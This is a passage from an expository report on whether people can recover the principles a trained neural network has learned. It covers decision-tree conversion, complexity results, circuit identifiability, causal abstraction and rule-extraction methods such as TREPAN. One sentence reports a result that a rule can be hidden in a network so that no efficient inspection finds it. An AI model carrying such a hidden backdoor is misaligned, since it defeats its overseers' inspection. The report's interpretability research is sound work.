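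The comparison also confuses two kinds of people who might lack access. Polanyi's cyclist and the stocking buyers lack access to *their own* principles, but the claim about networks is about outsiders, the designers who want to know what the network learned. In the stocking study, the outsiders, Nisbett and Wilson, did find a principle, "prefer the pair further to the right", which the people who followed it couldn't report and refused to believe. They found it by holding everything else constant and looking only at the choices.

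## What can be proved about recovering a rule from weights

Nisbett and Wilson had only the shoppers' choices as evidence, but someone with a network's weights has far more. For one very common kind of network, the weights are enough to write out everything it does as explicit rules. These rules may be much too long to read, though, and looking for a shorter version raises other difficulties.

### Turning a network into a tree

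A common kind of neural network uses rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU outputs the weighted total of its inputs if that total is positive and 0 if it isn't, so each unit is either on or off for a given input. When the on/off pattern is fixed, the network's output is a weighted sum of the original inputs plus a constant. If a small change to the input switches no unit on or off, the same formula still applies.

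In *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, Aytekin (2022) uses this fact to convert a network into a decision tree, a series of yes/no tests in which each answer determines the next test. The tree first tests whether each unit in the first layer is on. Given those answers, each second-layer unit's total is a known weighted sum of the original inputs, so the on/off test for that unit is also a test on the inputs. Every path ends in a formula for the output. The tree matches the network on every possible input, so its fidelity is 100 per cent.

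Aytekin states the result for any activation function, but it is much less useful for smooth ones. A smooth function has infinitely many slopes, so a single unit would need infinitely many branches.

As an example, Aytekin trained a network with four hidden units to square a number, using 5,000 values of x between −2.5 and 2.5. (The units were "leaky" ReLUs, which multiply a negative total by 0.3 instead of setting it to 0.) Four on/off tests give 16 paths, but most are impossible, such as any that requires x to be below −1.16 but not below 0.32. Only five paths remain after pruning. The last three columns below show the calculation for one value on each path.

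| Range of x | Network's formula | Example x | Network's output | True square |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| below −1.16 | −3.67x − 3.22 | −2 | 4.12 | 4 |
| −1.16 to 0.11 | −1.00x − 0.12 | 0 | −0.12 | 0 |
| 0.11 to 0.32 | 2.37x − 0.50 | 0.2 | −0.03 | 0.04 |
| 0.32 to 1 | 0.55x + 0.09 | 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| above 1 | 3.47x − 2.83 | 2 | 4.11 | 4 |

Apart from rounding, these five formulas are the whole network, and they don't contain the principle "multiply the number by itself". Aytekin notes that the network didn't learn the symmetry between x and −x. For x = 5, far outside the training range, it gives about 14.5 instead of 25. Recovery and survey both succeed here, but what they find is cruder than the principle an observer would have guessed from the outputs.

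In a second example, a network with two inputs learned to separate two crescent-shaped groups of points. Some leaves of its tree covered areas in which no training point fell. Tests on similar data would have missed those areas, but the tree shows what the network does there. So for a network this small, people can find the blind spots that Matthias thought were inaccessible.

### How large the tree can get

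If the first layer has 64 ReLUs, the tree has at least 2^64 (about 18 billion billion) branches before pruning, which Aytekin calls "already intractable". The number of branches left after pruning depends heavily on the number of inputs.

With two inputs, each pair of input values is a point on a plane, and each first-layer unit switches on or off across a straight line. The number of reachable on/off patterns equals the number of regions the lines cut the plane into. The k-th line crosses each earlier line at most once, so they cut it into at most k pieces, and each piece splits one region in two. Twenty units therefore make at most 1 + (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 211 regions. The unpruned tree has 1,048,576 paths, so at least 99.9 per cent of them are impossible.

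The same argument works in higher dimensions, where planes and their higher-dimensional counterparts take the place of lines. One layer of n units on d inputs cuts the input space into at most

C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d)

regions, where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n. For n = 20 and d = 2 this is 1 + 20 + 190 = 211 again. For n = 20 and d = 10 it is 616,666. Once there are at least as many inputs as units, the sum reaches 2 to the power n, and the geometry no longer guarantees any pruning. An image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs, so the limit for 64 units is the full 18 billion billion. Later layers can cut each region further.

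These are upper limits, and a trained network may have far fewer regions, but some networks come close. Jaakkola and Lee prove in *Locally Constant Networks* that M units are enough to represent a tree with 2^M leaves, because the branches share the same weights. Such a network is more compact than the tree written out in full. A faithful description always exists for a ReLU network, so recovery in the weaker sense is always possible in principle, but the same proof does not guarantee that a person could survey the description.

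### A long list and a short principle

There may be a short principle behind even a huge tree or rule list. One example is the rule that a string of twenty 0s and 1s is "odd" if it contains an odd number of 1s. This property is called parity, and XOR is parity for two inputs.

The parity rule for twenty inputs is "say 'odd' if the number of 1s is odd". Writing it as a list of cases of the form "if x1 is 1 and x2 is 0 and …, then odd" takes 524,288 cases. Each case must include all twenty inputs, because flipping a missing one would change the right answer while the case still applied. Each case therefore covers exactly one string, and half of the 1,048,576 strings are odd.

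A modest network can compute it. Give it twenty hidden units, all of which add up the inputs with weights of 1, and let the first fire when the sum exceeds 0.5, the next when it exceeds 1.5, and so on up to 19.5. The output unit adds their activations with weights that alternate between 1 and −1, and fires when the total exceeds 0.5. If seven inputs are 1, seven hidden units fire, and 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, so the output unit fires. An eighth brings the total back to 0. (With only two inputs and two hidden units, this is the XOR network from the beginning of the report.)

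The boundaries of these hidden units are all parallel, so they cut the input space into only 21 regions, one for each possible number of 1s. A tree that can test sums of inputs therefore needs 21 leaves, while one that tests a single input at a time needs 1,048,576. Both trees describe the same network and the same principle, so the difference in size comes entirely from the notation, as in Minsky's example of "at least ten of twenty".

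A person who extracts half a million rules from a network can't conclude that its principle is beyond human grasp, since a short version may exist, but they can't assume that one does. A classification of twenty-bit strings assigns one of two answers to each of 1,048,576 strings, so there are 2^1,048,576 possible classifications. There are fewer than 2^1,000,000 binary descriptions shorter than a million bits, so nearly all classifications have no description that short in any given language.

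A small network can't compute one of these typical classifications, because a file of its weights would be a short description of the classification. The parity network's 420 weights and 21 thresholds take up 14,112 bits at 32 bits each. But as with AlphaZero, a person may not be able to follow such a description even though it is short.

Producing a short principle proves that one exists. It is also possible to prove that none exists in a fixed format, as with the list of cases for parity. For descriptions in general, a theorem about Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that produces a given object) shows that no method can find the shortest one in every case.

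### The cost of finding a shorter description

Even in a fixed format, finding the shortest description can take a great deal of computation. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some method solves every instance in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody knows such a method for NP-hard problems, and none exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false.

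Later writers usually cite Golea's *On the complexity of rule extraction from neural networks and network-querying* (1996) for the result that finding the shortest list of if-then rules equivalent to a trained network is NP-hard.

Finding the shortest rule list for a network is hard because networks can imitate logical formulas. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) show how in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*. A ReLU with weight −1 and an added constant of 1 computes "not", and a ReLU with n weights of 1 and a constant of −(n − 1) computes "and". These two are enough to quickly build a network equivalent to any logical formula. The shortest rule list for "true" is empty exactly when no input makes the formula true. A fast method for finding shortest rule lists would therefore also quickly determine whether an arbitrary formula can be true, which is the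 best-known NP-complete problem.

Checking a proposed rule can also be hard. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) considers rules of the form "if the input has this property, the output has that one", which must hold for every input. Deciding whether such a rule holds is co-NP-complete for networks of ReLUs or threshold units. A single counterexample refutes a false rule, but nobody knows a general way to confirm a true one quickly. This matters for fidelity, because testing a sample of inputs can't show whether a rule has a few rare exceptions or none.

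Barceló and colleagues asked whether the common belief that some models are easier to interpret than others has a mathematical counterpart. They compared three classes of model with yes/no inputs: slightly generalised decision trees, in which branches may merge but no path tests the same feature twice; single threshold units; and ReLU networks with several layers. They considered only questions about a model's answer to a single input, such as why it turned down a particular application.

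| Question | Generalised decision trees | Single units | Multilayer networks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Would changing at most k features change the answer? | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Do these given features settle the answer, whatever the others are? | polynomial time | polynomial time | co-NP-complete |
| Do some k or fewer features settle the answer? | NP-complete | polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
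| With some features fixed, how many inputs get the answer "yes"? | polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Most computer scientists believe that problems in the class Σ₂ᵖ are harder than those in NP, and that the counting problems in #P are harder still. In the XOR network, no single feature determines the output for the input (1, 0), because changing the other one would change the output. In a network that computes ordinary "or", x1 = 1 is enough to determine the output.

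The multilayer networks come out worst or joint worst in every row, which supports the common belief. The comparison holds only if the complexity classes differ, as nearly everyone in the field assumes. But finding the smallest set of features that settles an answer is NP-complete even for decision trees. Converting a network into a tree first doesn't help much either, because "polynomial time" in the tree column refers to the size of the tree, which may be exponentially larger than the network. Aytekin's trees also test weighted sums, which Barceló and colleagues' trees don't allow.

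They also showed that finding the smallest change that flips a network's answer is harder for 36 layers than for 6, if the weights have few digits and a further unproved assumption about complexity classes holds. The problem is already NP-hard for networks with only a few layers.

The results above concern only inputs and outputs. To recover the method as well, a researcher has to find the parts of the network that compute the output. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied the search for circuits, which are subsets of a network's units. A circuit is sufficient if it gives the network's answer when all the other units are disabled. It may be sufficient locally, for a known set of inputs, or globally, for all possible inputs. The basic task is to find a sufficient circuit of at most a given size for a single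 input.

Many versions of the task of finding a circuit, the part of a network responsible for a given behavior, have been proved NP-hard, and they remain hard in shallower networks. Many are also hard to approximate, so a researcher can't count on a fast method to find a circuit close to the smallest one, or to give the right answer with high probability.

Some more modest tasks are tractable. For example, a researcher can efficiently find a sufficient circuit with one known breaking point, a unit whose removal spoils the behaviour, if the circuit is allowed to include unnecessary units. For a single input, the researcher removes units one at a time until the answer changes, then puts the last one back. The remaining circuit is sufficient, and the restored unit is a breaking point.

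### Whether the worst cases matter

The hardness proofs encode a difficult logical formula or graph problem in a network's weights. A method that worked on every network would have to work on that one too, but training isn't designed to produce such networks. Problems that are hard in the worst case can still be solvable in practice. For example, software routinely determines whether enormous logical formulas from chip design can be satisfied, although the general problem is NP-complete. Barceló and colleagues list their reliance on worst-case analysis as a limitation, along with their restriction to questions about single inputs.

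*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) goes further in reply, arguing that networks should develop structure that people can find, because they have to perform complex tasks with a limited number of weights and a limited repertoire of operations. The paper compares the present state of research with the early days of molecular biology, when living things also looked impossibly complicated, and expects that people can fully reverse-engineer networks with a comparable amount of effort. Nobody has shown this to be true of large networks.

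Adolfi and colleagues defend worst-case analysis by arguing that researchers know too little about trained networks to say which helpful assumptions hold. They add that existing methods often find circuits that disagree with one another or fail to reproduce the behaviour, and take this as a sign that the problem is hard in practice. It may be, but the methods may also fail because they are crude. A worst-case proof does not establish a minimum amount of computation for analysing the networks people actually train.

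If the usual assumptions about complexity are right, the proofs show that no method is both fast and correct for every network. They don't identify any particular network whose principle is out of reach. For any finite network with yes/no inputs, somebody with enough time could try every combination of inputs. With twenty inputs, an ordinary computer can do this almost instantly. With a hundred, there are about 10^30 combinations, so a researcher needs a faster method that exploits some structure in the network, and whether the network has such structure is an empirical question.

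*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can deliberately hide a rule in a network so that no efficient inspection finds it. This result gives no reason to expect ordinary training to produce such rules.

### Two networks with one function

A researcher who finds a short, faithful description of a network's computation may still have the wrong one. Identifiability is the question of whether the evidence singles out one description.

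Some of the ambiguity is harmless. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to change a network's weights without changing its outputs. The simplest is to swap two hidden units along with all their connections. A layer of 20 hidden units can be ordered in about 2.4 billion billion ways, all of which give the same function. Swapping changes only the units' positions in the file, so each unit still does what it did before.

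Other differences go deeper. The first XOR network had a hidden unit A that fires when at least one input is 1 and a unit B that fires when both are. Here is a second one:

- Hidden unit C fires when x1 − x2 exceeds 0.5.
- Hidden unit D fires when x2 − x1 exceeds 0.5.
- The output unit fires when either C or D fires.

C fires only for the input (1, 0) and D only for (0, 1), so the second network gives the same outputs as the first, and no test of inputs and outputs can distinguish them. But the first network works by "at least one, and not both", while the second works by "x1 without x2, or x2 without x1".

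Inspecting the weights can distinguish the two networks. In the first, weakening the connection from A to the output changed the answers to both (1, 0) and (0, 1). In the second, similarly reducing the weight on C's outgoing connection to 0.4 changes only the answer to (1, 0). By Davies's criterion, the second network therefore contains two narrower rules that together cover the same cases as the first network's single rule.

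The example gets harder if one network contains both mechanisms. Let its output unit fire when A − B + C + D exceeds 0.5:

| x1 | x2 | A | B | C | D | A − B + C + D | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This network still computes XOR, and it continues to do so if either pair of units, A and B or C and D, is removed. Each pair is a sufficient circuit, but would fail to compute XOR if it lost a unit. A researcher who found only one pair would have a faithful and minimal account, but an incomplete one because it would omit the other pair.

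Removing one unit at a time can make a unit look necessary for computing XOR when it isn't. The network still works if A, C or D is removed, but it fails without B, because A then makes it fire for (1, 1). Yet C and D compute XOR correctly with both A and B removed. A circuit found on a single input can also mislead. For (1, 0), A alone is sufficient, but over all four inputs A alone computes "or".

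Researchers who look for mechanisms either find a circuit and then interpret it, or start with a candidate algorithm and look for the part of the network that carries it out. Méloux and colleagues (2025) tried both approaches on small networks trained on Boolean functions such as XOR, where they could enumerate the candidate explanations. With the first approach, they found different circuits that reproduced the same network's behaviour, and a single circuit allowed several interpretations. With the second, several algorithms passed the tests for whether the network was carrying them out, and a single algorithm could be matched to different parts of the network.

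Larger systems have a similar problem. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) suggests that the biggest challenge in finding circuits may be that different search methods find different circuits for the same language model behaviour. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes a study in which just rephrasing the prompts that defined a behaviour changed the circuit considerably. These differences may come from noise in the search as well as from real alternatives in the network.

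Having several valid explanations isn't always a problem. The four-unit network contains both circuits, so "it computes XOR in two ways at once" is a better description than either circuit alone. Méloux and colleagues also raise the possibility that an explanation needn't be unique if it lets people predict and control the network. That is reasonable for someone who only wants to know what the network will do, but it is less helpful for finding out which principle the network contains, because the rival explanations may give different principles.

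### Fitting an algorithm to any network

Many researchers test a proposed explanation by a method called causal abstraction. They write down an algorithm with named intermediate steps, match each step to something inside the network, and check that changing a step's result has the same effect on the output as changing the matching part of the network. In the first XOR network, the step "are both inputs 1?" matches B. When the network runs on (1, 1), B is 1. If we then run it on (1, 0) but set B to 1, A − B becomes 0 and the output changes from 1 to 0. The algorithm's output changes in the same way if we change the answer to "are both inputs 1?" from no to yes.

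In larger networks, a step of the algorithm may correspond to a pattern across many units, so researchers convert the activations into a new set of numbers, change some of them, and convert the set back into activations. The conversion is called an alignment map, and a computer learns it by trial and error. The score is the share of these changes after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts.

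Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the alignment map can be as complicated as one likes. They proved that any algorithm for a task then fits any network that solves it, given four further assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so that no information about the input is lost.
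- In every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.

This is roughly because an unlimited map can work as a lookup table. If every input produces distinct activations, the map can translate them into the value that the algorithm's intermediate step should have for that input. After someone changes that value, the map can translate the result back into activations that produce the required output.

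The theorem doesn't apply to the small XOR networks because their threshold units discard information. In the second network, the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) both set C and D to 0. No map, however complicated, can recover from those two values whether at least one input is 1, so the first network's algorithm can't fit the second network's hidden units. Large networks tend to preserve more information, and Sutter and colleagues show that, ignoring rounding, transformers with random weights almost surely satisfy the assumption about distinct activations.

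They also tried to learn such maps in practice. In one task, a small network received four groups of numbers and had to judge whether the statements "the first two groups are equal" and "the last two groups are equal" were both true or both false. With linear maps, which could only rotate or reflect the activations, the algorithm that computes both equalities fitted the early layers much better than the third layer. With more flexible maps, it fitted every layer almost perfectly, and its score exceeded 80 per cent even in networks with random weights.

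Another task used Pythia, a family of language models in several sizes. The models read sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" and had to supply the missing name. The proposed algorithm determines the order in which the names appear and uses it to choose the name. Only the two larger sizes tested, with 160 million and 410 million weights, learned the task. Yet with flexible maps, the algorithm perfectly fitted models of every size before any training, when their weights were random. A model with random weights can't be solving the task, so the perfect fit must have come from the map.

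One reply is to allow only simple maps, such as linear ones. Linear maps fitted the largest Pythia model well only once it was fully trained, and their scores rose roughly in step with its performance on the task, so the restricted test distinguishes a model that has learned something from one that hasn't. But the test depends on the assumption that networks store information in a form linear maps can pick out. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some concepts aren't stored that way, so a linear test could miss them.

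They also note that their theorem proves only that a suitable map exists. The map in the proof requires complete knowledge of the network and its activations, which they compare to extreme overfitting, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. One of their own algorithms, which copies the first group of numbers before comparing anything, never scored much above 50 per cent, even with flexible maps. However, they tested the maps on examples held back from training, so the near-perfect fits to random models were not merely memorised.

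The complexity of the map may be useful evidence. An algorithm that fits through a simple map is a better candidate for what the network is doing than one that needs a complicated map. As the 410-million-weight model learned the task, simpler and simpler maps were enough. But Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. An earlier debate about probes, which are classifiers trained to read information out of activations, ended without settling the same question.

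## Extracting if-then rules from trained classifiers

An analyst who can choose any mapping between an algorithm and a network can make almost any algorithm fit. Rule extraction removes much of that freedom by requiring the answer to be a set of if-then rules or a decision tree. *Rule Extraction* (Zhou, 2004) traces the idea to Gallant, who in 1988 used a neural network as the knowledge base of an expert system and wrote a routine that derived rules from the network to explain the system's conclusions. Gallant's work came two years before Minsky named the Problem of Opacity and sixteen years before Matthias's paper.

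El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, reviewed 89 papers and counted 81 distinct methods. Many date from the 1990s. Interest in rule extraction then declined, perhaps because interest in neural networks did too, but it has revived in recent years.

Most methods take one of two approaches. A decompositional method works from the weights. It finds a rule for each hidden and output unit, then combines these rules until only inputs and outputs remain. A pedagogical method ignores the weights, runs the network on many inputs, and learns rules from the answers. (Methods that look inside the network but produce only input-output rules are "eclectic".)

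On the XOR network, a decompositional method would find that A is on if at least one input is 1, that B is on if both are, and that the output is 1 if A is on and B is off. Combining these rules gives "at least one, but not both". A pedagogical method would record the network's four answers and look for a rule that fits them. It would treat the other XOR network, with hidden units C and D, the same way because that network gives the same answers.

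### Reading rules from the weights

Towell and Shavlik write in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks* that finding out why a trained network makes a particular decision is "all but impossible". In their solution, from the early 1990s, a program called KBANN first builds a network from rules that experts already believe. Each conclusion in the rules becomes a unit, with large weights on the connections from its conditions. KBANN also adds connections with small weights, so that training can bring in features the experts left out. Before training, the network gives exactly the same answers as the rules. Training on examples then changes the weights, and the last step is to turn the network back into rules.

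The obvious way to extract rules is to look for every set of connections whose weights add up to more than the unit's threshold, and write each set as a rule. Towell and Shavlik call this the SUBSET method. The number of sets grows exponentially with the number of connections, so in practice researchers have to cut the search short. The rules it finds are also often repetitive.

Towell and Shavlik noticed that SUBSET's lists often contained patterns of the form "at least M of these N conditions", and designed a method, usually called M-of-N, that looks for such rules directly. Their example is a unit, Z, with seven inputs and a threshold of 10.9. The weights are 6.2, 6.0 and 6.0 on inputs A, C and F, and 1.2, 1.2, 1.0 and 1.0 on the other four.

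The method first groups similar weights, here three large ones and four small ones. It then replaces each weight with its group's average, about 6.1 for the large weights and 1.1 for the small ones. Next it checks whether each group can change whether the unit fires. The four small weights together contribute at most 4.4.

| How many of A, C and F are 1 | Lowest total | Highest total | Does Z fire? |
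| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0 | 4.4 | never |
| one | 6.1 | 10.5 | never |
| two | 12.2 | 16.6 | always |
| three | 18.3 | 22.7 | always |

The method drops the small inputs because they never change the answer, which leaves the rule "Z is on if at least two of A, C and F are". Even though the method averaged the weights, this rule matches the original unit on all 128 combinations of inputs, because with the original weights one large input and all the small ones add up to at most 10.6, while two large inputs add up to at least 12.0.

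If the threshold were slightly lower, at 10.0, one large input together with all four small ones would also make the unit fire, and the rule would need a second clause. In real networks, the elimination step is usually less exact. The method runs the training examples through the network and drops any group that none of these examples needs for a correct answer, even if an example outside the training set might need it. It then retrains the thresholds to correct the resulting errors. The final rules exactly describe this simplified network, which differs slightly from the one originally trained.

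### The DNA experiments

Towell and Shavlik tested the method on two problems from molecular biology. In one, the network had to recognise promoters, short stretches of DNA where the machinery that reads a gene attaches. The 106 examples were each 57 letters long, and half were promoters. The experts' rules came from the biological literature and required an exact match with certain typical sequences. Real promoters rarely match perfectly, so the rules classified all 106 examples as non-promoters, which was correct for half of them. In the other problem, the network had to find splice junctions, the boundaries between the parts of a DNA sequence that a cell keeps and the parts it cuts out when making a protein. The experts' rules were right on 61 per cent of these examples.

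On examples not used in training, the M-of-N rules were about as accurate as the networks and clearly more accurate than SUBSET's rules in both problems. On the training examples, the M-of-N rules had a fidelity of 99 per cent for promoters and 93 per cent for splice junctions, compared with about 87 per cent for SUBSET's rules on each. But for splice junctions, a standard program that learned rules directly from the data was about as accurate as the M-of-N rules.

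The promoter network had about 3,000 connections. Towell and Shavlik print nine rules extracted from it, compared with fourteen in the experts' set. The extracted set has none of the experts' four rules about the twist of the DNA molecule. Another program for correcting rules had also dropped those four, which suggests that the data did not support them. The remaining rules mostly concern the same positions as the experts' rules but accept a partial match. One of them applies if a total score exceeds 10. It adds 3.0 points for each letter that matches one pattern and smaller amounts for matches with two others, and subtracts 0.7 for each match with a fourth.

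The paper calls the rule set "somewhat murky", which is fair, but the set is short enough for a biologist to study. The paper also notes that the rules can be rewritten in a form close to the tables of weights that biologists already used for such sequences. For this network, people recovered a good approximation of what it had learned and could survey it. They also learned two things they could use, that an imperfect match is often enough and that the twist rules add little.

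The result depends heavily on how the network was initialized. The method assumes that each unit is always nearly on or nearly off, and that training hasn't much changed what the unit stands for. Towell and Shavlik found both to be true of their networks, but KBANN had given the units their meanings before training. They say that the method is limited to such networks, because networks with random starting weights violate its assumptions. Matthias and Minsky had networks with random starting weights in mind.

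The method also produced rules that the experts had not supplied. In *Constructive Induction in Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, Towell, Craven and Shavlik (1991) extracted rules for features that a network had constructed during training. Each of these rules specifies when a feature is present, but a person still has to work out what, if anything, biologists would call it.

### Learning a tree from the network's answers

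A few years later, Craven and Shavlik removed the need for specially built networks by extracting rules without looking inside the network. In his doctoral thesis, Craven (1996) treats extraction as a learning problem. His algorithm, TREPAN, learns a decision tree from examples labelled by the network instead of the usual human-labelled ones, and it can query the network for as many labels as it needs.

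TREPAN addresses a weakness of ordinary decision trees. Each test in a tree divides the examples, so later tests are chosen using very few of them. If 303 patients pass through four successive tests that each split them evenly, about 19 are left on each branch. TREPAN makes up new cases that satisfy all the tests leading to a branch and runs the network on them. In the experiments that follow, it considered at least 1,000 cases before choosing each test.

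In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik grow the tree by having TREPAN expand, at each step, the branch with the greatest estimated gain in fidelity. The estimate is the share of cases that reach the branch multiplied by the share of those cases on which the tree and the network disagree. If 40 per cent of cases reach one branch and the tree disagrees with the network on 10 per cent of them, the branch scores 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. Another branch, which only 10 per cent of cases reach but where the tree disagrees with the network on half of them, scores 0.05, so TREPAN expands that one first.

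Each test in a TREPAN tree can be an M-of-N expression, which is true when at least M of its N conditions hold. TREPAN starts with the best test on a single feature, then tries adding conditions one at a time, sometimes raising M as well. It stops expanding a branch when the network very probably puts nearly all cases there in the same class, and it stops altogether when the tree reaches the user's size limit.

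Craven and Shavlik set the limit at 15 tests and tried TREPAN on four problems. The voting data use votes in the US Congress as features, the heart data describe patients by 13 features, and the other two problems concern DNA. The networks had at most one hidden layer, with no more than 40 units. C4.5 is a widely used program that learns decision trees directly from the data.

| | Heart disease | Promoters | Protein-coding DNA | Voting |
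| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Examples | 303 | 468 | 20,000 | 435 |
| Network's accuracy | 84.5% | 90.6% | 94.1% | 92.2% |
| TREPAN's accuracy | 81.8% | 87.6% | 91.4% | 90.8% |
| C4.5's accuracy | 71.0% | 84.4% | 90.3% | 89.2% |
| TREPAN's fidelity to the network | 94.1% | 85.7% | 92.4% | 95.9% |
| Average number of tests, TREPAN | 11.8 | 9.2 | 10.0 | 11.2 |
| Average number of tests, C4.5 | 17.5 | 11.2 | 155.0 | 20.1 |

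TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's in all four problems, significantly so in all but the promoter problem, and they had fewer tests. But each TREPAN test can list several conditions, so the difference in size is smaller than it looks. TREPAN's protein-coding trees had 36 conditions to C4.5's 155, but its promoter trees had about 24 to C4.5's 11. The most striking result was in heart disease, where a tree learned from the network's answers beat a tree learned from the patients' diagnoses by almost 11 percentage points. The network had evidently learned something that C4.5 missed, and TREPAN captured much of it in a tree with about a dozen tests, which a doctor could apply by hand.

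Craven and Shavlik measured a tree's comprehensibility by counting its tests and conditions, though they say comprehensibility is hard to measure. A doctor might not understand even a short tree if it combines conditions in a way that makes no medical sense.

### A principle or a copy

TREPAN's trees describe what a network answers. It is much less clear that they describe anything the network contains.

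Craven and Shavlik mention as an advantage that TREPAN could also extract trees from a nearest-neighbour classifier, which stores all its training examples and gives each new case the class of the most similar one. Such a classifier is close to the "large store of resemblances" that a network might turn out to be. It contains no statement of which features decide a class, yet TREPAN would still produce a tree from it. So a short, faithful tree can't show that the system behind it follows a rule.

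The fidelity figures also make the trees look slightly better than they are, because two classifiers that are both usually right will usually agree, even if they have nothing else in common. C4.5 built its tree without using the voting network, but the two can disagree only when at least one of them is wrong, so they must agree on at least 81.4 per cent of cases. TREPAN's 95.9 per cent is well above that minimum, but less impressive than it would be if the minimum were 50 per cent.

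Shared mistakes are a better sign that the tree and the network share a principle. For problems with two classes, the published averages are enough to calculate how many mistakes they share, because the two disagree exactly when only one of them is wrong. In the promoter problem, the network is wrong on 9.4 per cent of cases, the tree on 12.4 per cent, and they disagree on 14.3 per cent. They are therefore both wrong on (9.4 + 12.4 − 14.3) / 2 = 3.75 per cent, so the tree repeats only about 40 per cent of the network's mistakes. Much of their agreement may come simply from both being right. In the voting problem, the same calculation gives 83 per cent, so the tree follows the network closely even where the network is wrong.

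The M-of-N rules have the same weakness, although they are extracted from the network's weights. On the splice-junction training examples, they matched the network's answer 95 per cent of the time when the network was right, but only 31 per cent when it was wrong.

A pedagogical method can achieve the weaker kind of recovery, which is matching the network's answers, and people can often survey and use the rules it extracts. It can't achieve the stronger kind, matching the network's steps, because it uses only inputs and outputs. A customer who can send queries to a company's network but can't inspect it could still run TREPAN on it. The extracted tree may be enough for a bank that wants to predict which loans its network will refuse, but it has little bearing on the claim that people can't reach the principles in the weights. Someone with the weights can still use the tree as a hypothesis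 and check whether any part of the network does what the tree describes.

### Rules proved for every input

Thrun's *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* presents a way to extract rules that hold for every input they cover, not just for a sample of those inputs. The method doesn't require the network to have been built or trained in any special way.

His method, validity-interval analysis, gives each unit a range within which its activation must lie. To test a rule, the method starts from the assumption that the rule is false for some input, then calculates the resulting range for every unit by working forwards and backwards through the layers. If any range is empty, no such input exists and the rule is proved.

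The XOR network can illustrate this if its inputs may take any value between 0 and 1. One possible rule is "if both inputs are at most 0.2, the output is 0". If this rule failed for some pair of inputs, the output would be 1. A − B would then exceed 0.5, so A would be on, and the inputs would add up to more than 0.5. But two inputs of at most 0.2 add up to at most 0.4. The rule therefore holds for all the infinitely many input pairs it covers, and proving it doesn't require running the network on any of them.

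Thrun finds rules by starting from a single case and widening the ranges a little at a time, as long as the proof still works. In the example, both limits can rise to 0.25. At 0.3 the proof fails, as it should, because two inputs of 0.3 add up to 0.6 and the output is 1.

For larger networks, the method checks one layer of weights at a time, so it may fail to confirm a true rule, though it never confirms a false one. Some compromise like this is hard to avoid because checking such rules is provably co-NP-complete.

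Thrun applied the method to a network that had learned, from 8,192 examples, how the joint angles of a robot arm determine the position of its tip. He wanted rules for telling safe positions from those in which the arm would hit the table. Under one of the simple rules he extracted, the arm is safe if the second joint's angle is at most 90.5 degrees and the third's is at most 27.3 degrees, whatever the angles of the other three joints. This rule covers 17.1 per cent of all possible positions.

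Most rules covered far less, especially near the boundary between safe and unsafe.

| Number of rules | Share of positions covered |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 30.2% |
| 100 | 47.8% |
| 1,000 | 61.6% |
| 10,000 | 84.4% |

The problem comes largely from the shape of the rules. Each rule limits each input separately, so it covers a box, and boxes fit badly against a slanted or curved boundary. In the XOR example, the network outputs 0 for all inputs that add up to 0.5 or less, which form a triangle. The largest square that fits in the corner, with sides of 0.25, covers half of the triangle. Adding two smaller squares brings the total to 75 per cent, and adding four still smaller ones brings it to 87.5 per cent, but no finite number of squares can fill the triangle. A single rule about the sum, "if x1 + x2 is at most 0.5", covers all of it. Rules about sums would help less with the robot arm, whose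 boundary is curved.

Thrun doubted that any technique would ever turn arbitrary networks into rule sets that are both accurate and compact. "Neural networks are their own best description", he wrote. If he is right about some network, its designers can have proven rules for most of what it does without having a principle they can grasp as a whole. His rules also don't describe the network's steps, because they relate only inputs to outputs, even though the proofs pass through the hidden units. Zhou classes the method as pedagogical, apparently for this reason, while El Mekkaoui and colleagues call it eclectic.

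### When better rules are worse

In several early experiments, the extracted rules classified new cases better than the network they came from, and researchers tended to report this as a success. Towell and Shavlik suggested that extraction reduces overfitting by removing some of the accidental details of the training examples that the network learned along with the general pattern.

Zhou thinks that such results show a confusion about the goal. The usual standard at the time required rules to be faithful to the network, accurate about the world, consistent from one training run to another, and comprehensible. Zhou points out that the first two can conflict. When the network gets a case wrong, rules that repeat the mistake lose accuracy, while rules that correct it lose fidelity. Rules that are more accurate than the network therefore can't be fully faithful to it. An algorithm that Zhou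 had published with colleagues a year earlier could produce either high fidelity with moderate accuracy or the reverse, depending on its settings, and the standard gave no basis for choosing between them.

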